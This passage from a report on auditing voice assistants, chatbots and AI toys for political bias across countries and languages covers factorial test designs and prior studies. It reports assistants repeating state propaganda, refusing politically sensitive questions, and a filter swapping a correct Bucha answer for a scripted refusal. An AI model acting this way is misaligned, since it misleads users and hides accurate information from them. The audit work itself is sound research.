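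Donated records are a poor way to detect personalization, since a family that asks about a candidate once leaves no second answer to compare. The records may also arrive late or incomplete. In the Echo study, Amazon took about 12 days on average to return the inferred interests, and its responses to later requests lacked the interest file for five of the ten personas. But only donations, among these methods, show how often families ask about politics and in what words. An auditor could take 50 such questions, remove the names, and play each one repeatedly to speakers with different histories. This would show whether a speaker's history makes a large difference to its answers on questions that people actually ask, which neither donations nor personas could show alone.

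## How can the effect of country and language be isolated?

Iqbal and colleagues gave their Echos different histories but kept them all in one area. An auditor who compares countries has to vary the location instead and keep every device's history blank. But speakers in Berlin and Toronto would still differ in several ways, any of which could change their answers to political questions.

### Five country markers

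A speaker has at least five markers of its country. One is the hardware version, because companies sell different models in different places. According to The Ambient's *We explain how to get Echo functionality no matter your destination*, the international Echo lacked location-specific news and some skills (voice apps, often from other companies). Another is the account region, a setting in the owner's account that affects Alexa's features, skills, local news and "personality", according to Amazon's *Update Country Settings for Access to Country Specific Features*.

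Language is a separate setting that users can choose for each Echo. The stated address is whatever the owner types into the app. Amazon uses it for "weather, time, and other features" (*Change Your Alexa Device Location*) but does not list the other features. The network address identifies the home's internet connection and reveals the home's rough location.

The network address is the easiest of the five to fake. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a device's traffic out through a computer in another country, but the speaker is still logged in to the same account. If the account, hardware, language and stated address are all German, a Canadian network address gives Amazon little reason to treat the speaker as Canadian.

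### When the network address matters

A website that people use without logging in can show very different results depending on the visitor's network address. DFRLab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* compares Yandex searches made from Russian and American addresses in March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A search for "Facebook.com" returned nothing from the Russian address and 932,000 results from the American one. A search for "war in Ukraine" from Russia also showed a notice that Russian law had required Yandex to leave out some links.

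Comparing results from IP addresses in different countries reveals only suppression that depends on the address. To detect what a provider hides from everyone, an auditor also needs a second provider as a benchmark. DFRLab used Google as the benchmark when it tested Yandex's image search with a well-known picture of Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russian state television, interrupting the live news with an anti-war sign. Yandex returned no copies, even when DFRLab searched from an American address.

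These were individual searches, which can mislead. In *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies*, Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars (2022) searched Yandex for "Smart Voting", the opposition's tactical voting project, several times on most days around Russia's 2021 election. A link to the project's website appeared only once in eleven days. Someone who searched only then would have concluded that Yandex was not removing the link.

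The network address seems to matter much less for devices with an account. In *Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices*, Ren, Dubois and colleagues (2019) tested 81 household devices, including speakers with Alexa and Google Assistant, across laboratories in Boston and London that had 26 models in common. They used the same synthetic voice in both places, opened accounts in each laboratory's country, and then repeated the experiments with the network addresses swapped.

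The study measured which companies received data from the devices. The shared models contacted 74 outside computing providers from Boston and 70 from London. After the swap, the figures were 72 and 69. One Chinese rice cooker did switch from Alibaba's servers to Kingsoft's. For the shared speakers alone, the counts went from 3 and 5 to 5 and 4, but these numbers are too small to interpret.

This is only indirect evidence about political answers, because a smart speaker can contact the same server and still get a different reply. Ren and colleagues also changed only the network address. They always kept the hardware and the account together, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

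### Which combinations do providers allow?

Amazon is fairly permissive about combining account regions and device languages. *AVS International* gives the example of Ben, a German speaker in Seattle, who keeps the United States as his account region and sets his device to German. He can talk to Alexa in German but still gets American skills. An auditor could use this setup to separate the effect of language from that of account region. Skills come from national stores, though some stores serve two countries, such as Germany and Austria. The auditor should therefore check that no skill is supplying the answers.

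Switching an account to another country can take 24 hours, and the owner then has to set up skills and routines again. Separate accounts are more practical, again with at least two of each kind. Leaving voice recognition off is also safer. When it fails, Amazon advises users to check that the language matches the country (*Can't Set Up Alexa Voice ID*), so it may work on ordinary devices but fail on those with mismatched settings, which the auditor needs.

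Google restricts the available languages by country, at least for its older assistant. Google's *Change the language of your voice assistant* lists only German for smart speakers in Germany, and only English and Spanish in the United States, so an audit can't ask the same questions in German in both countries. However, smart speakers in Italy and Spain both support Italian and Spanish, and those in Belgium and Canada both support English and French. Within each pair, an audit can test both languages in both countries to separate the effect of language from that of country.

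For the newer Gemini for Home, Google lists countries and languages separately and warns that a supported language may not yet be available in the user's country. Two of its help pages conflict on whether Germany is included, so the auditor has to try each setting. A home that switches to Gemini can't switch back, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. By default, Google filters answers on sensitive topics for guests. An auditor's synthetic voice may well count as a guest, so the filter setting has to be the same in every country.

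Apple's HomePod has been able to speak French, German and Canadian English in any region since a 2018 update (MacRumors, 2018). But in June 2026, after a dispute with regulators, Apple (2026) announced that it had no timeline for offering the newer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that a French version was due in October. A French speaker in Montreal could therefore get Siri AI on an iPhone before one in Paris, and comparing their assistants would mean comparing two generations of software.

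### Thirty-two versions of one speaker

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of five markers makes Alexa answer differently in Germany and Canada. Each marker can be German or Canadian, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. With 40 questions asked five times each, one combination takes 200 queries and all 32 take 6,400. At one query a minute, that is about 107 hours, or 80 evenings at the pace of the 2019 Alexa audit.

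To find the effect of the account region, the auditor compares the average for the 16 combinations that have a German account with the average for the 16 that have a Canadian one. The other four markers are split evenly on both sides, so their effects cancel out. The auditor can use the same 6,400 answers to find the effect of each of the other markers, and of markers acting together.

Changing one marker at a time on a fully German device would take only six combinations. But this would miss rules that depend on two markers, and such rules exist. On devices bought elsewhere, Apple disables its AI features if the user is in mainland China *and* the account region is also mainland China. An auditor who started with a fully foreign device and changed each marker separately would conclude that neither mattered. (The rule may not last, since Apple announced in October 2026 that a test version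 would enable some of these features in China, according to MacRumors.)

A half-fraction design halves the number of combinations to test and can still detect most such pairs. The auditor keeps only the combinations with an even number of Canadian markers: one with none, ten with two and five with four. Across these 16 combinations, the four possible arrangements of any two markers still appear equally often.

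| Design | Combinations | Queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker at a time | 6 | 1,200 | 20 |
| Half-fraction | 16 | 3,200 | 53 |
| Half-fraction plus the fully Canadian device | 17 | 3,400 | 57 |
| Full design | 32 | 6,400 | 107 |

In return, the auditor can no longer separate the effect of one marker from the joint effect of the other four, or the joint effect of two markers from that of the other three. This is usually a reasonable risk, because joint effects of three or four markers tend to be small. But the results would be misleading if Amazon applied its Canadian rules only when all five markers were Canadian. The even half has no device with five Canadian markers, so the auditor would find no effect. The odd half has one, but each marker would appear to have an eighth of the full effect on its own.

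Ordinary households are also most likely to own the fully German and fully Canadian devices, which fall into different halves, so a single half leaves one of them out. The missing one is worth adding as a 17th combination, which requires 200 more queries. Cutting the design further, to eight combinations, would mix the effects of single markers with those of pairs, and Apple's rule for China shows that this is risky.

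Some combinations will be blocked. The auditor should record each block as a finding, because a household with that combination can't get an answer either. If all the blocked combinations share one marker value, such as Canadian hardware, the auditor can use only German hardware and cross the other four markers, which again makes 16 combinations. The results then apply only to German hardware. If the blocks are scattered, choosing another pair of countries may be easier.

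The marker that triggers a block can differ by country. Heise's *Apple devices from China* recounts that before Apple's AI features officially reached the European Union, users there could get them fairly easily by logging in with an American account. That would not have worked on an iPhone from mainland China. 9to5Mac reported that the features stayed off even after the owner left the country and changed the settings. An auditor who had found in Europe that access depended on the account region would have been wrong to assume the same for iPhones from mainland China.

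### An election audit with automated users

The best available model for a cross-country political audit is *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot around the 2024 elections for the European Parliament and the US presidency. Bots, which are automated browsers, queried the search engines, typing at a human pace and scrolling through the results. Each bot connected through a home network address in one of five EU countries (Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal) or 15 US counties. Searches from all locations ran at the same time, each in a fresh browser.

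The researchers collected about 4,360 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers to neutral questions, such as "who should I vote for european elections 2024?" They counted how often each political family appeared in the answers and compared its share of mentions with its share in polls, earlier election results and news coverage.

In Europe, the radical right's share of Google's political mentions was 30 points above its share in the polls, 32 above its previous election result and 17 above its share of news coverage. The other search engines also overrepresented it. The pattern held in most countries, but not for Google in Germany and Austria. In the United States, both parties appeared about equally often, with no notable difference between Republican and Democratic areas. But 83% of the issues in Google's results matter more to Republicans, or 62% excluding the economy.

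The chatbots were more balanced. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more often than expected from polls, but not more often than the news media did, and both chatbots mentioned Green parties more than expected. Damião and colleagues did not score tone, so a headline warning voters about a party counted the same as one praising it. The results therefore do not show that the systems favored anyone's arguments.

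The study is better suited to comparing search engines than to isolating the effect of country or language. The bots ran the European searches in English on 6 June and in the local languages on 7 June, so a difference between languages could be due to a change in the news. Ireland's searches were in English on both days, so they could be used to check how much results changed overnight. The European chatbot test used only each country's main language, so country and language changed together, except between Germany and Austria, which share German.

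The paper also reports that refusals varied by country, but its figures conflict. Copilot refused 20% of the European questions overall yet at least 25% in every country, which is impossible if both figures cover the same answers. ChatGPT's overall rate is 10%, and its national rates run from 17% to 50%. The model is GPT-4o in the main text but GPT-3.5 in an appendix, which also dates some of the European answers to June 2025, a year after the vote. The search results don't depend on these details, but the national differences in refusals need a new test.

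An auditor adapting the method to speakers would have to change more than the network address and browser language, the bots' only country markers. A speaker also needs a blank account, a stated address and the right hardware. The bots' simultaneous searches are worth copying, because a political scandal can easily break partway through a 57-hour audit. The auditor can ask each question in all the combinations before moving to the next, ideally on several speakers at once in separate rooms.

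Counting mentions would be harder with a speaker, because it gives one answer per query, while a page of search results gave the researchers eight chances to find a party's name. On Bing in Europe, only 7% of results mentioned any political party, politician or group. At the same rate, a speaker's answers to the 200 queries for one combination would yield 14 mentions, too few to divide among five political families. Questions that ask for a list of parties would produce more mentions.

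The study also suggests that an auditor would probably learn more from those 200 queries by asking 100 questions twice than by asking 40 questions five times. Bots that sent the same search at the same moment got nearly identical results, with differences typically less than a twentieth as large as those between queries. The researchers therefore treated each query, not each bot, as a separate piece of evidence. A language model's answers vary more, so an auditor needs to ask each question at least twice to measure random variation.

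### Is it the language or the market?

If an Italian-speaking device in Italy and a Spanish-speaking one in Spain give different answers, the cause could be the language or the market. The same problem arises with Alice, whose Russian and English answers can differ. The way to find out is to test both languages in both countries, as Google's older speakers allow for Italy and Spain. The refusal rates in this table are invented to show three possible results:

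| Cause | Italian in Italy | Italian in Spain | Spanish in Italy | Spanish in Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Market only | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Both together | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

An auditor who tested only ordinary local devices would see 10% and 30% in all three cases. Testing the two mixed devices as well distinguishes the cases. A language effect more likely comes from the underlying model's training or from speech recognition, and a market effect from the provider's national rules, filters or news sources. The distinction also matters to Spanish-speaking families in Italy, because only a language effect would carry over to their devices there.

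Translation can accidentally create a language effect. Damião and colleagues translated their questions with ChatGPT and checked the results by hand, but small differences remained. "Top issues" became *Themen* (topics) in German and *problemy* (problems) in Polish. The Polish version of "who should I vote for?" uses the verb form *powinienem*, which marks the person asking as a man, while the English leaves gender unspecified. A woman would say *powinnam*. In an audit of smart speakers, the masculine form might also clash with a female synthetic voice asking the question.

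An auditor can measure the noise from translation by commissioning two independent translations of every question. If a smart speaker's answers differ as much between two Polish versions as between Polish and German, there is no evidence of a language effect. Another translator should translate each version back into the original language to catch changes in wording, such as "issues" becoming "problems".

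Contested names need separate treatment, because a faithful translation can change their political meaning. The Falklands are called the Malvinas in ordinary Spanish, but in English "Malvinas" suggests sympathy with Argentina's claim to the islands. The auditor can ask about the islands under both names in both languages and compare all four answers. In Russia, even the word "war" was contested in 2022. DFRLab notes that Google told its Russian translators not to use it for the invasion of Ukraine, to avoid legal trouble. A question about the "war" and one about the "special operation" are therefore best treated as mirrored prompts.

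The people who score the answers need to know the language and its politics. Makhortykh and colleagues had two such coders classify 119 web pages about Smart Voting. The coders agreed on the type of every page, but disagreed about the political stance of 24 pages and about conspiracy claims on 26. If one team scores the Russian answers and another the English ones, a disagreement of this size could easily be mistaken for a difference between the languages. Some bilingual coders should therefore score answers in both languages. They can also score a sample of originals alongside their translations, without knowing which is which, to see whether the language alone changes the score.

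Party labels cause a similar problem. Damião and colleagues took their party families from a survey of political scientists, which classes Poland's Law and Justice as conservative. But they grouped it with the radical right, while counting other conservative parties as mainstream. Because Law and Justice is one of Poland's largest parties, an auditor should publish the results under both labels.

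### Remote testing or local partners?

Remote testing is cheap and fast, but the auditor has to trust the connection. Earlier research had found that some VPN servers are not in the countries their sellers advertise, so Makhortykh and colleagues, who used a commercial VPN, confirmed with location services that their searches appeared to come from Saint Petersburg. Damião and colleagues lost some results because connections failed or search engines blocked the bots. Their first supplier had few addresses in Republican areas, so they added a second, which they could not use for Yahoo. They therefore have less Yahoo data, and the shortage is probably greatest in Republican counties.

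A local partner has a real home internet connection, can buy the local hardware and will notice if a question sounds foreign. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest paying online workers in the region to run the searches, which could also show how local people phrase them. But a partner's kitchen may be noisier than the auditor's, and the effect of the noise would then look like a national difference. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by giving both laboratories the same equipment and the same synthetic voice. For a political audit, each laboratory should also host a few smart speakers from the other country, so that the effect of the hardware can be separated from the effect of the location.

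A partner abroad may need to run only part of the design. The auditor could set up a smart speaker in Berlin as fully Canadian, with a VPN, and ask a partner in Toronto to put the same 200 queries to an identical speaker at the same times. If the answers differ no more than those of two speakers in the same room, the auditor can run the other combinations from Berlin. If they differ more, something other than the IP address is revealing the Berlin speaker's location, and the remaining tests must be run in both cities. In some countries, running those tests locally would expose the partner to legal risk.

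## What do Russian and Chinese assistants say at home and abroad?

In Russia, both the provider and a researcher's local partner face legal risk. Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, hinted at the provider's risk at a forum in May 2024, when officials asked why Alice would not talk about the war in Ukraine. "Avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now," he said, because a bad answer would most likely have led to a ban.

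The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* reports that Valery Fadeyev, the head of the presidential Human Rights Council, complained about two Russian assistants, Alice and the social network VKontakte's Marusia. Both had refused to discuss the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk or the massacre of civilians in Bucha in early 2022. ChatGPT surprised him by giving both sides' views. Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, objected to giving both views to a child who asks about Bucha, saying "the child should have one answer". Earlier that month Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward", partly for dodging questions about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera.

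Auditors rarely get an explanation as direct as Kraynov's. Recordings of Alice's silence could not have shown whether it came from fear of punishment, a technical limit or a general rule against politics. But his explanation was about Alice's silences in 2024, and the officials were pressing Yandex to make Alice answer instead.

### Seven questions in three languages

By January 2026, Alice was repeating Kremlin claims, at least in Russian. Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research project Policy Genome, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Each concerned a well-documented fact that Russian propaganda disputes, such as who was responsible for the killings in Bucha. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that Alice endorsed Kremlin claims in 86% of its Russian answers and never refused to answer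 in Russian. In English, it refused 86% of the same questions. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused or endorsed Kremlin claims, according to Nilsson-Julien in *Russia's war in Ukraine*.

The percentages look like fractions of very small numbers:

| Result | Published share | Matching count |
|---|---|---|
| Alice in Russian, endorsed a Kremlin claim | 86% | 6 of 7 |
| Alice in English, refused | 86% | 6 of 7 |
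| DeepSeek in Russian, endorsed Kremlin claims or terms | 29% | 2 of 7 |
| DeepSeek in Russian, misleading | 14% | 1 of 7 |
| Western assistants, accurate | 86% to 95% | 18 to 20 of 21 |
| Western assistants, treated a fact as a matter of perspective | 5% to 19% | 1 to 4 of 21 |

Every percentage is consistent with one answer to each question in each language. Two rounds with identical results would produce the same percentages, but a single round is the simplest explanation. If so, the 86% represents six answers out of seven and is a very rough estimate. Even if the seven questions were a random sample of all such questions, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to almost 100%.

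The evidence for a difference between the languages is much stronger. If language had no effect on refusals, a split of six to none would occur in only about one in 200 such tests.

When Samokhodskyi asked Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, his screen recording shows that it wrote a factually correct answer, then replaced it seconds later with a refusal. He appears to have been using Alice as an on-screen chatbot, and he doesn't mention a speaker in any of his accounts. A speaker that waited for the final text would say only the refusal, so the listener wouldn't know there had been another answer. One that started talking while the model was still writing might stop mid-sentence, which an auditor could easily mistake for a bad connection.

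Samokhodskyi's op-ed, *I tested Russia's AI*, concludes that Alice "knows the truth" and that Yandex programmed Alice to hide it. The recording does show that something blocked a correct draft after the model had written it. But such a filter produces refusals, and Alice refused none of the Russian questions, so the filter can't explain the false answers in Russian. Those probably come from an earlier stage, such as the training texts, Yandex's instructions or the Russian web pages Alice retrieved. The op-ed also describes the results as an "information weapon". The evidence better supports the more modest description on the project's own method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, which says the aim is "not to prove intent or infer causality".

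Samokhodskyi varied the language but not the country, so his results don't show whether Alice answers a Russian speaker in Riga differently from one in Moscow. DFRLab's comparison of Yandex searches from Russian and American addresses suggests that location can matter, but it dates from 2022 and tested a search engine rather than an assistant.

### Alice in English, six months later

In July 2026, Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) used newly opened free accounts to ask five chatbots the same nine questions about the war, in English and within two hours. Alice gave full answers to six. It said that the conflict was a war, whatever Russia officially called it, and that international legal analysis had described it as an act of aggression.

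The other three questions were about who started the war, who was responsible for starting it and who was responsible for continuing it. Each time, Alice replied that it could be mistaken on some topics and that it was best to stay silent. Res Publica's *Censored AI*, an article from a Lithuanian civil-resistance group, quotes almost the same sentence as the one that replaced the Bucha answer. Giving identical answers to different questions is a good sign that the reply is scripted.

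The script does not cover every case, though. Alice first refused in Russian, although the question was in English. When the testers told it to answer in English, it replied, "Russia." An auditor who stopped at the first reply would have recorded a refusal and missed the accusation against the Russian government.

Alice refused three of nine questions in this test and apparently six of seven in January, but the questions were different, so the two tests can't show whether Yandex has loosened its rules. Asking all 16 questions in both languages, five times each, would take 160 queries, or two evenings at the pace of the 2019 Alexa audit. It would also show whether Alice calls the war a war in Russian.

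### What 156,000 answers add

A much larger study found the opposite language pattern for Yandex. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues at Ghent University (2025) examined 156,486 replies from 14 models to the prompt "Tell me about [name]", using the names of 2,371 political figures. They asked in the six official languages of the United Nations, where the model supported them. YandexGPT refused 27.0% of these requests in Russian and less than 15% in English. GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, refused 33.5% in Russian and 7.5% in English.

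In Policy Genome's test, Alice refused nothing in Russian and nearly everything in English. That test differs from the one by Noels and colleagues in so many ways that the results could both be right. Noels and colleagues tested YandexGPT 4 Lite, an older model, without the rest of Alice. They also asked open questions about people, which leave more room for a harmless answer than a question about who committed a massacre. Yandex may also have responded to the 2024 criticism by writing approved answers in Russian for the most sensitive topics. Res Publica reports that a Russian state academy later ranked Alice first for agreement with national values, which would be consistent with this explanation but can't show what Yandex changed.

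In the Ghent figures, YandexGPT refused 26.1% of the requests in Spanish, almost as many as in Russian. These figures don't support Res Publica's further argument that YandexGPT refused far less often in foreign languages, and that this proves its purpose is to isolate Russians.

The birthplace of the political figure gives a clearer picture:

| Refusal rate by birthplace | Russia | China | United States |
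|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | 38.1% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| YandexGPT | 30.5% | 21.1% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek | 0.5% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 3.4% | 6.7% | 1.5% |
| Wenxiaoyan (Baidu) | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini with default filters | 1.0% | 0.9% | 8.0% |

Five of the six assistants most often refused requests about people born in their developer's own country. The Russian pattern is less clear than the table suggests, because YandexGPT also refused 28.2% of requests about people from Asian countries other than China. The Chinese rates are based on only 57 people born in China, so DeepSeek's 5.8% is roughly 20 refusals across all six languages.

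Baidu's model, Wenxiaoyan, is the exception, and it shows why an auditor can't judge a system by its refusals alone. Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions, where a model failed to mention a crime, or a contribution to fighting one, that at least 80% of the models mentioned. In English, that many models accused nine people born in China of a crime. Wenxiaoyan left out the accusation for three of the nine, the highest share of any model. The sample is tiny, though, and Wenxiaoyan's answers are also shorter, so they leave out more on any subject.

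### A toy cat's test records

Outsiders usually have to guess what happens inside an assistant when it doesn't answer a question. For Talking Tom, an AI toy cat sold in China, they have the maker's records, which contain hundreds of questions the company's testers asked the toy, along with its replies. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, gave the records to the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media.

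Most of the questions were ones a child might ask, such as how to spell "elephant", but others were political. On different dates and with different test models, testers told the toy that they thought Xi Jinping was autocratic. In one exchange, it replied that this was completely wrong, praised Xi as a leader whom the people deeply love, listed his achievements and suggested talking about something happier. In another, it said that Tibet had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times.

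The toy gave no spoken reply to some prompts. When a tester said "Taiwanese separatists", the records show that the model produced an answer but the toy never said it aloud. Questions about the war in Ukraine and about who owns the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan also claims, failed with a code that marked them as not reviewed. The China Media Project takes this as a sign of sensitive keywords. A tester who mentioned the "Beijing Tiananmen incident" got no response at all.

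A parent in the room would have heard the same silence each time, just as if the toy had misheard the question. The 2019 method of sorting replies into silences and apologies would therefore miss most of what the records show. An outside auditor could recover some of that information by timing the silences, since a system that writes an answer and then suppresses it may take longer than one that blocks the question immediately.

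These records date from the product's development, when the company was still adjusting the model. They are excellent evidence of what the company worried about, but weaker evidence of what the toys now on sale say.

### The rules behind the tests

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". They also forbid promoting terrorism, extremism, discrimination and other illegal content. Providers must register a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching it to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had been registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

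Talking Tom's model probably comes from the company West Lake Xinchen, whose main model appears to have completed the process in December 2023. The toy's maker still tested the finished product. That makes sense if the maker is responsible for what the toy says, because the maker's instructions or a child's odd phrasing could lead to a response that the developer's tests had missed.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. According to CEIAS's summary, the Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. They compared models at one point in time,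 and no developer was randomly assigned to a country.

Companies also comply with the same rules in different ways. Alibaba's and Baidu's models both have to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration, but in the Ghent study only Alibaba's refused any requests about people born in China. Chinese law alone therefore doesn't fully explain any particular answer.

### A plush toy in an American home

An AI toy sold in the United States has given Beijing's view of Taiwan, even though the Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and did not require the toy to do so. NBC News bought and tested five AI toys in the United States in December 2025. When its reporters asked a plush toy called Miiloo whether Taiwan was a country, it repeatedly lowered its voice and insisted that "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", according to Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch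 voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti*. Miiloo was among the top inexpensive results in Amazon searches for AI toys for children.

The answer closely resembles Talking Tom's sentence about Tibet. The toys may share a model or a filter, but the phrase is also standard in Chinese official language, so any model trained on enough Chinese news could reproduce it.

The change in volume may be a better clue. If Miiloo's voice got quieter only for political answers, the system may have produced those answers differently, for example by playing prerecorded audio. The auditor could check by measuring the loudness of 50 ordinary answers and 50 political ones. Counting how often the toy gave Beijing's line would also help, because the Santa Clara article says only that it did so "at times".

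NBC tested more toys in November 2026, and some switched from English to Mandarin without warning, as Tangermann (2026) notes in *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. Such switches are a source of error in an audit because a model may take different political positions in different languages, as DeepSeek did in English and Russian, so the log should record the language of every reply.

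None of these tests compares one product's behavior at home and abroad. Testers have tried Miiloo in the United States and Talking Tom in China, but these are different toys. A direct comparison would involve buying the Chinese and export versions of one toy and asking both the same questions in both languages. This may need to happen soon, since Amazon was removing AI toys from its store by early December 2026. However, the brands listed in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) don't include Miiloo's maker.

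### Was it the model, the maker or the law?

Several tests can narrow down where an answer like Miiloo's comes from:

| Test | If the political answer disappears or changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the underlying model directly | The maker's instructions, sources or filters are the likely cause | The model's training is the likely cause |
| Ask another maker's toy that uses the same model | The first maker probably added something | The model, or a filter supplied with it, is more likely |
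| Describe Taiwan without naming it | A keyword probably triggers the answer | A keyword filter is unlikely |
| Ask the version sold in the other country | The maker adapts the product to each market | One version serves everyone |

The last test comes closest to isolating the law's effect, but a maker might still adapt its toy to please customers. A law acts through the people who train models, write instructions and maintain lists of forbidden words, so a recording can't show its effect separately. A change in answers just after a change in the rules, or a statement like Kraynov's, is better evidence of the law's influence.

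Auditors also use the wording of refusals to infer what caused them. Noels and colleagues assumed that a refusal repeated word for word came from a filter and that a varied one came from the model's training. Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals in Russian were repeated sentences, which under this assumption points to a filter. YandexGPT's results are harder to interpret. In Spanish, it gave a repeated refusal to 21.2% of requests and a varied one to 4.9%, but in Russian the figures were 4.0% and 23.0%. Yandex may have trained its model to refuse in Russian and filtered it in Spanish. But it may also have written many different refusals in Russian and only a few in Spanish, in which case some scripted Russian refusals would have been too rare to count as repeated.

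The first test in the table became easier to run in September 2026, when Yandex released an open model called Alice AI Foundation, which it says it built from scratch without foreign components (CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026)). An auditor can now put Policy Genome's seven questions to a Yandex model outside the Alice assistant and see whether, in Russian, it also blames Ukraine for the war.

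The Ukrainian data journalism site Texty.org.ua worked with the group OpenBabylon on *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, which put 2,803 questions in English to 27 downloadable models. Each question had four possible answers, ranging from pro-Ukrainian to pro-Russian. This format suits models that may not have been trained to converse.

However, the open model may not be the one that answers people at home. The previous model, Alice AI LLM, is closed and has three times as many parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The origin of Yandex's models is also disputed. In July 2026 German Gref, the head of Sberbank, which sells a competing model, said that YandexGPT-5 was an adapted version of Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex denied depending on outside models, as Kommersant's *«Яндекс» ответил на слова Грефа о зависимости компании от китайского ИИ* (2026) reports. If Gref were right,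 Alice's answers could reflect both Chinese training and Russian filtering, so neither country's rules alone would explain them.

Even a model from a country without such rules can reproduce censorship. If censors have removed certain views from its training texts, it may become less likely to express them. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call this censorship bias. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research in which Western models avoided topics that China prohibits when asked in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China, but not in the traditional characters used in Taiwan.

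This complicates voice audits, because the speech recognition software determines whether spoken Mandarin is transcribed in simplified or traditional characters. The same spoken question could get a franker answer on a device set up for Taiwan. An auditor who questions a smart speaker in Mandarin should check which script the transcript uses.

### Would a child ask about Taiwan?

Many parents would object that no child asks a plush toy about the status of Taiwan, and that these tests only show what reporters can provoke. The objection is partly fair, as it was for PIRG's toy tests, because Talking Tom's testers and NBC's reporters were also looking for troubling answers.

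A child with a globe or a classmate from Taipei could easily ask, "Is Taiwan a country?" The toy's maker evidently thought political questions likely enough, or risky enough, to have staff work on them. Ashmanov's complaint in Moscow was also about children. He wanted Alice to give them a single account of Bucha, so at least one influential person expected children to ask about it and thought the answer mattered.

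Rare questions can also expose a rule that affects common ones. A filter that blocks the word "Taiwan" may stop a toy from helping with geography homework or talking about a grandmother's birthplace. An auditor could test for this by asking 20 innocent questions that contain sensitive words, such as what people in Taiwan eat for breakfast, and 20 similar questions about Portugal. If the toy failed more often on the Taiwan questions, the problem would affect even families who have never discussed politics with it. Only donated recordings from real homes could show how often children raise politics.

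### The same test for Western devices

All seven of Policy Genome's questions were about Russian propaganda. Western assistants did well on them, but Western governments and media have spent years rebutting the false claims involved. A fair comparison would also include false stories that circulated on the Ukrainian side, such as the "Ghost of Kyiv", a fighter pilot whom Ukraine's air force later acknowledged to be a legend. An assistant that corrects Russian falsehoods but repeats Ukrainian ones is taking a side.

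The scoring must separate facts from disputes. It is a fact that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Samokhodskyi also faulted Grok for calling the question of who "provoked" the conflict "highly contentious", but that wording leaves room to argue about motives. Asking who invaded would be a stricter test. The US government does not formally recognize Taiwan as a country, so if the answer key accepted only "yes" to whether Taiwan is a country, an assistant that described American policy correctly would fail. Miiloo's fault was to present one side of a dispute as the only possible view. To test an American device for the same fault, an auditor could ask whether Western Sahara belongs to Morocco. The United States has said since 2020 that it does, while the United Nations still lists it as a non-self-governing territory.

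Audits should also check the sources that Western systems cite. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the invasion of Ukraine in five Western European languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, though some may have done so to refute them. A smart speaker that left out the refutation would repeat Alexa's mistake with Full Fact.

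Omissions are harder to compare fairly. The Ghent researchers based their standard for what an answer should contain on what most of their models said, and most of those models were Western. They acknowledge that this may exaggerate omissions by the other models. A better standard would be a list of facts about each politician that raters from several countries agree on before hearing any answers.

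Finally, auditors should ask every device questions that are awkward for its home country's government. They could write ten questions each about Russia, China and the United States, then ask each device all 30 five times, in English and in its home language. They should then measure the gap between how a device treats its home country and how it treats the other two, because a device that is equally reticent about all three may just be cautious.

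In the Ghent results, Gemini with its default filters on had a gap of about seven points on this measure, compared with about five for DeepSeek. Google may have had better reasons, such as caution around elections, and DeepSeek may say more misleading things when it does answer. But an auditor who counted only refusals, and did not know which company made which model, would have picked Gemini as the one protecting its own country's politicians.

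## What stops a researcher from testing a device across a border?

A researcher in Berlin who wants to ask Alice, Alexa and a Chinese toy the same 30 questions needs a device from each country, an account for each device and somewhere to store the recordings. Different laws and contracts apply at each step. Asking the questions is mostly a contractual issue, and the most likely penalty is a closed account. Publishing the answers can be a crime in Russia, where the person who plugged in the speaker is in the most danger.

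### Buying and registering the device

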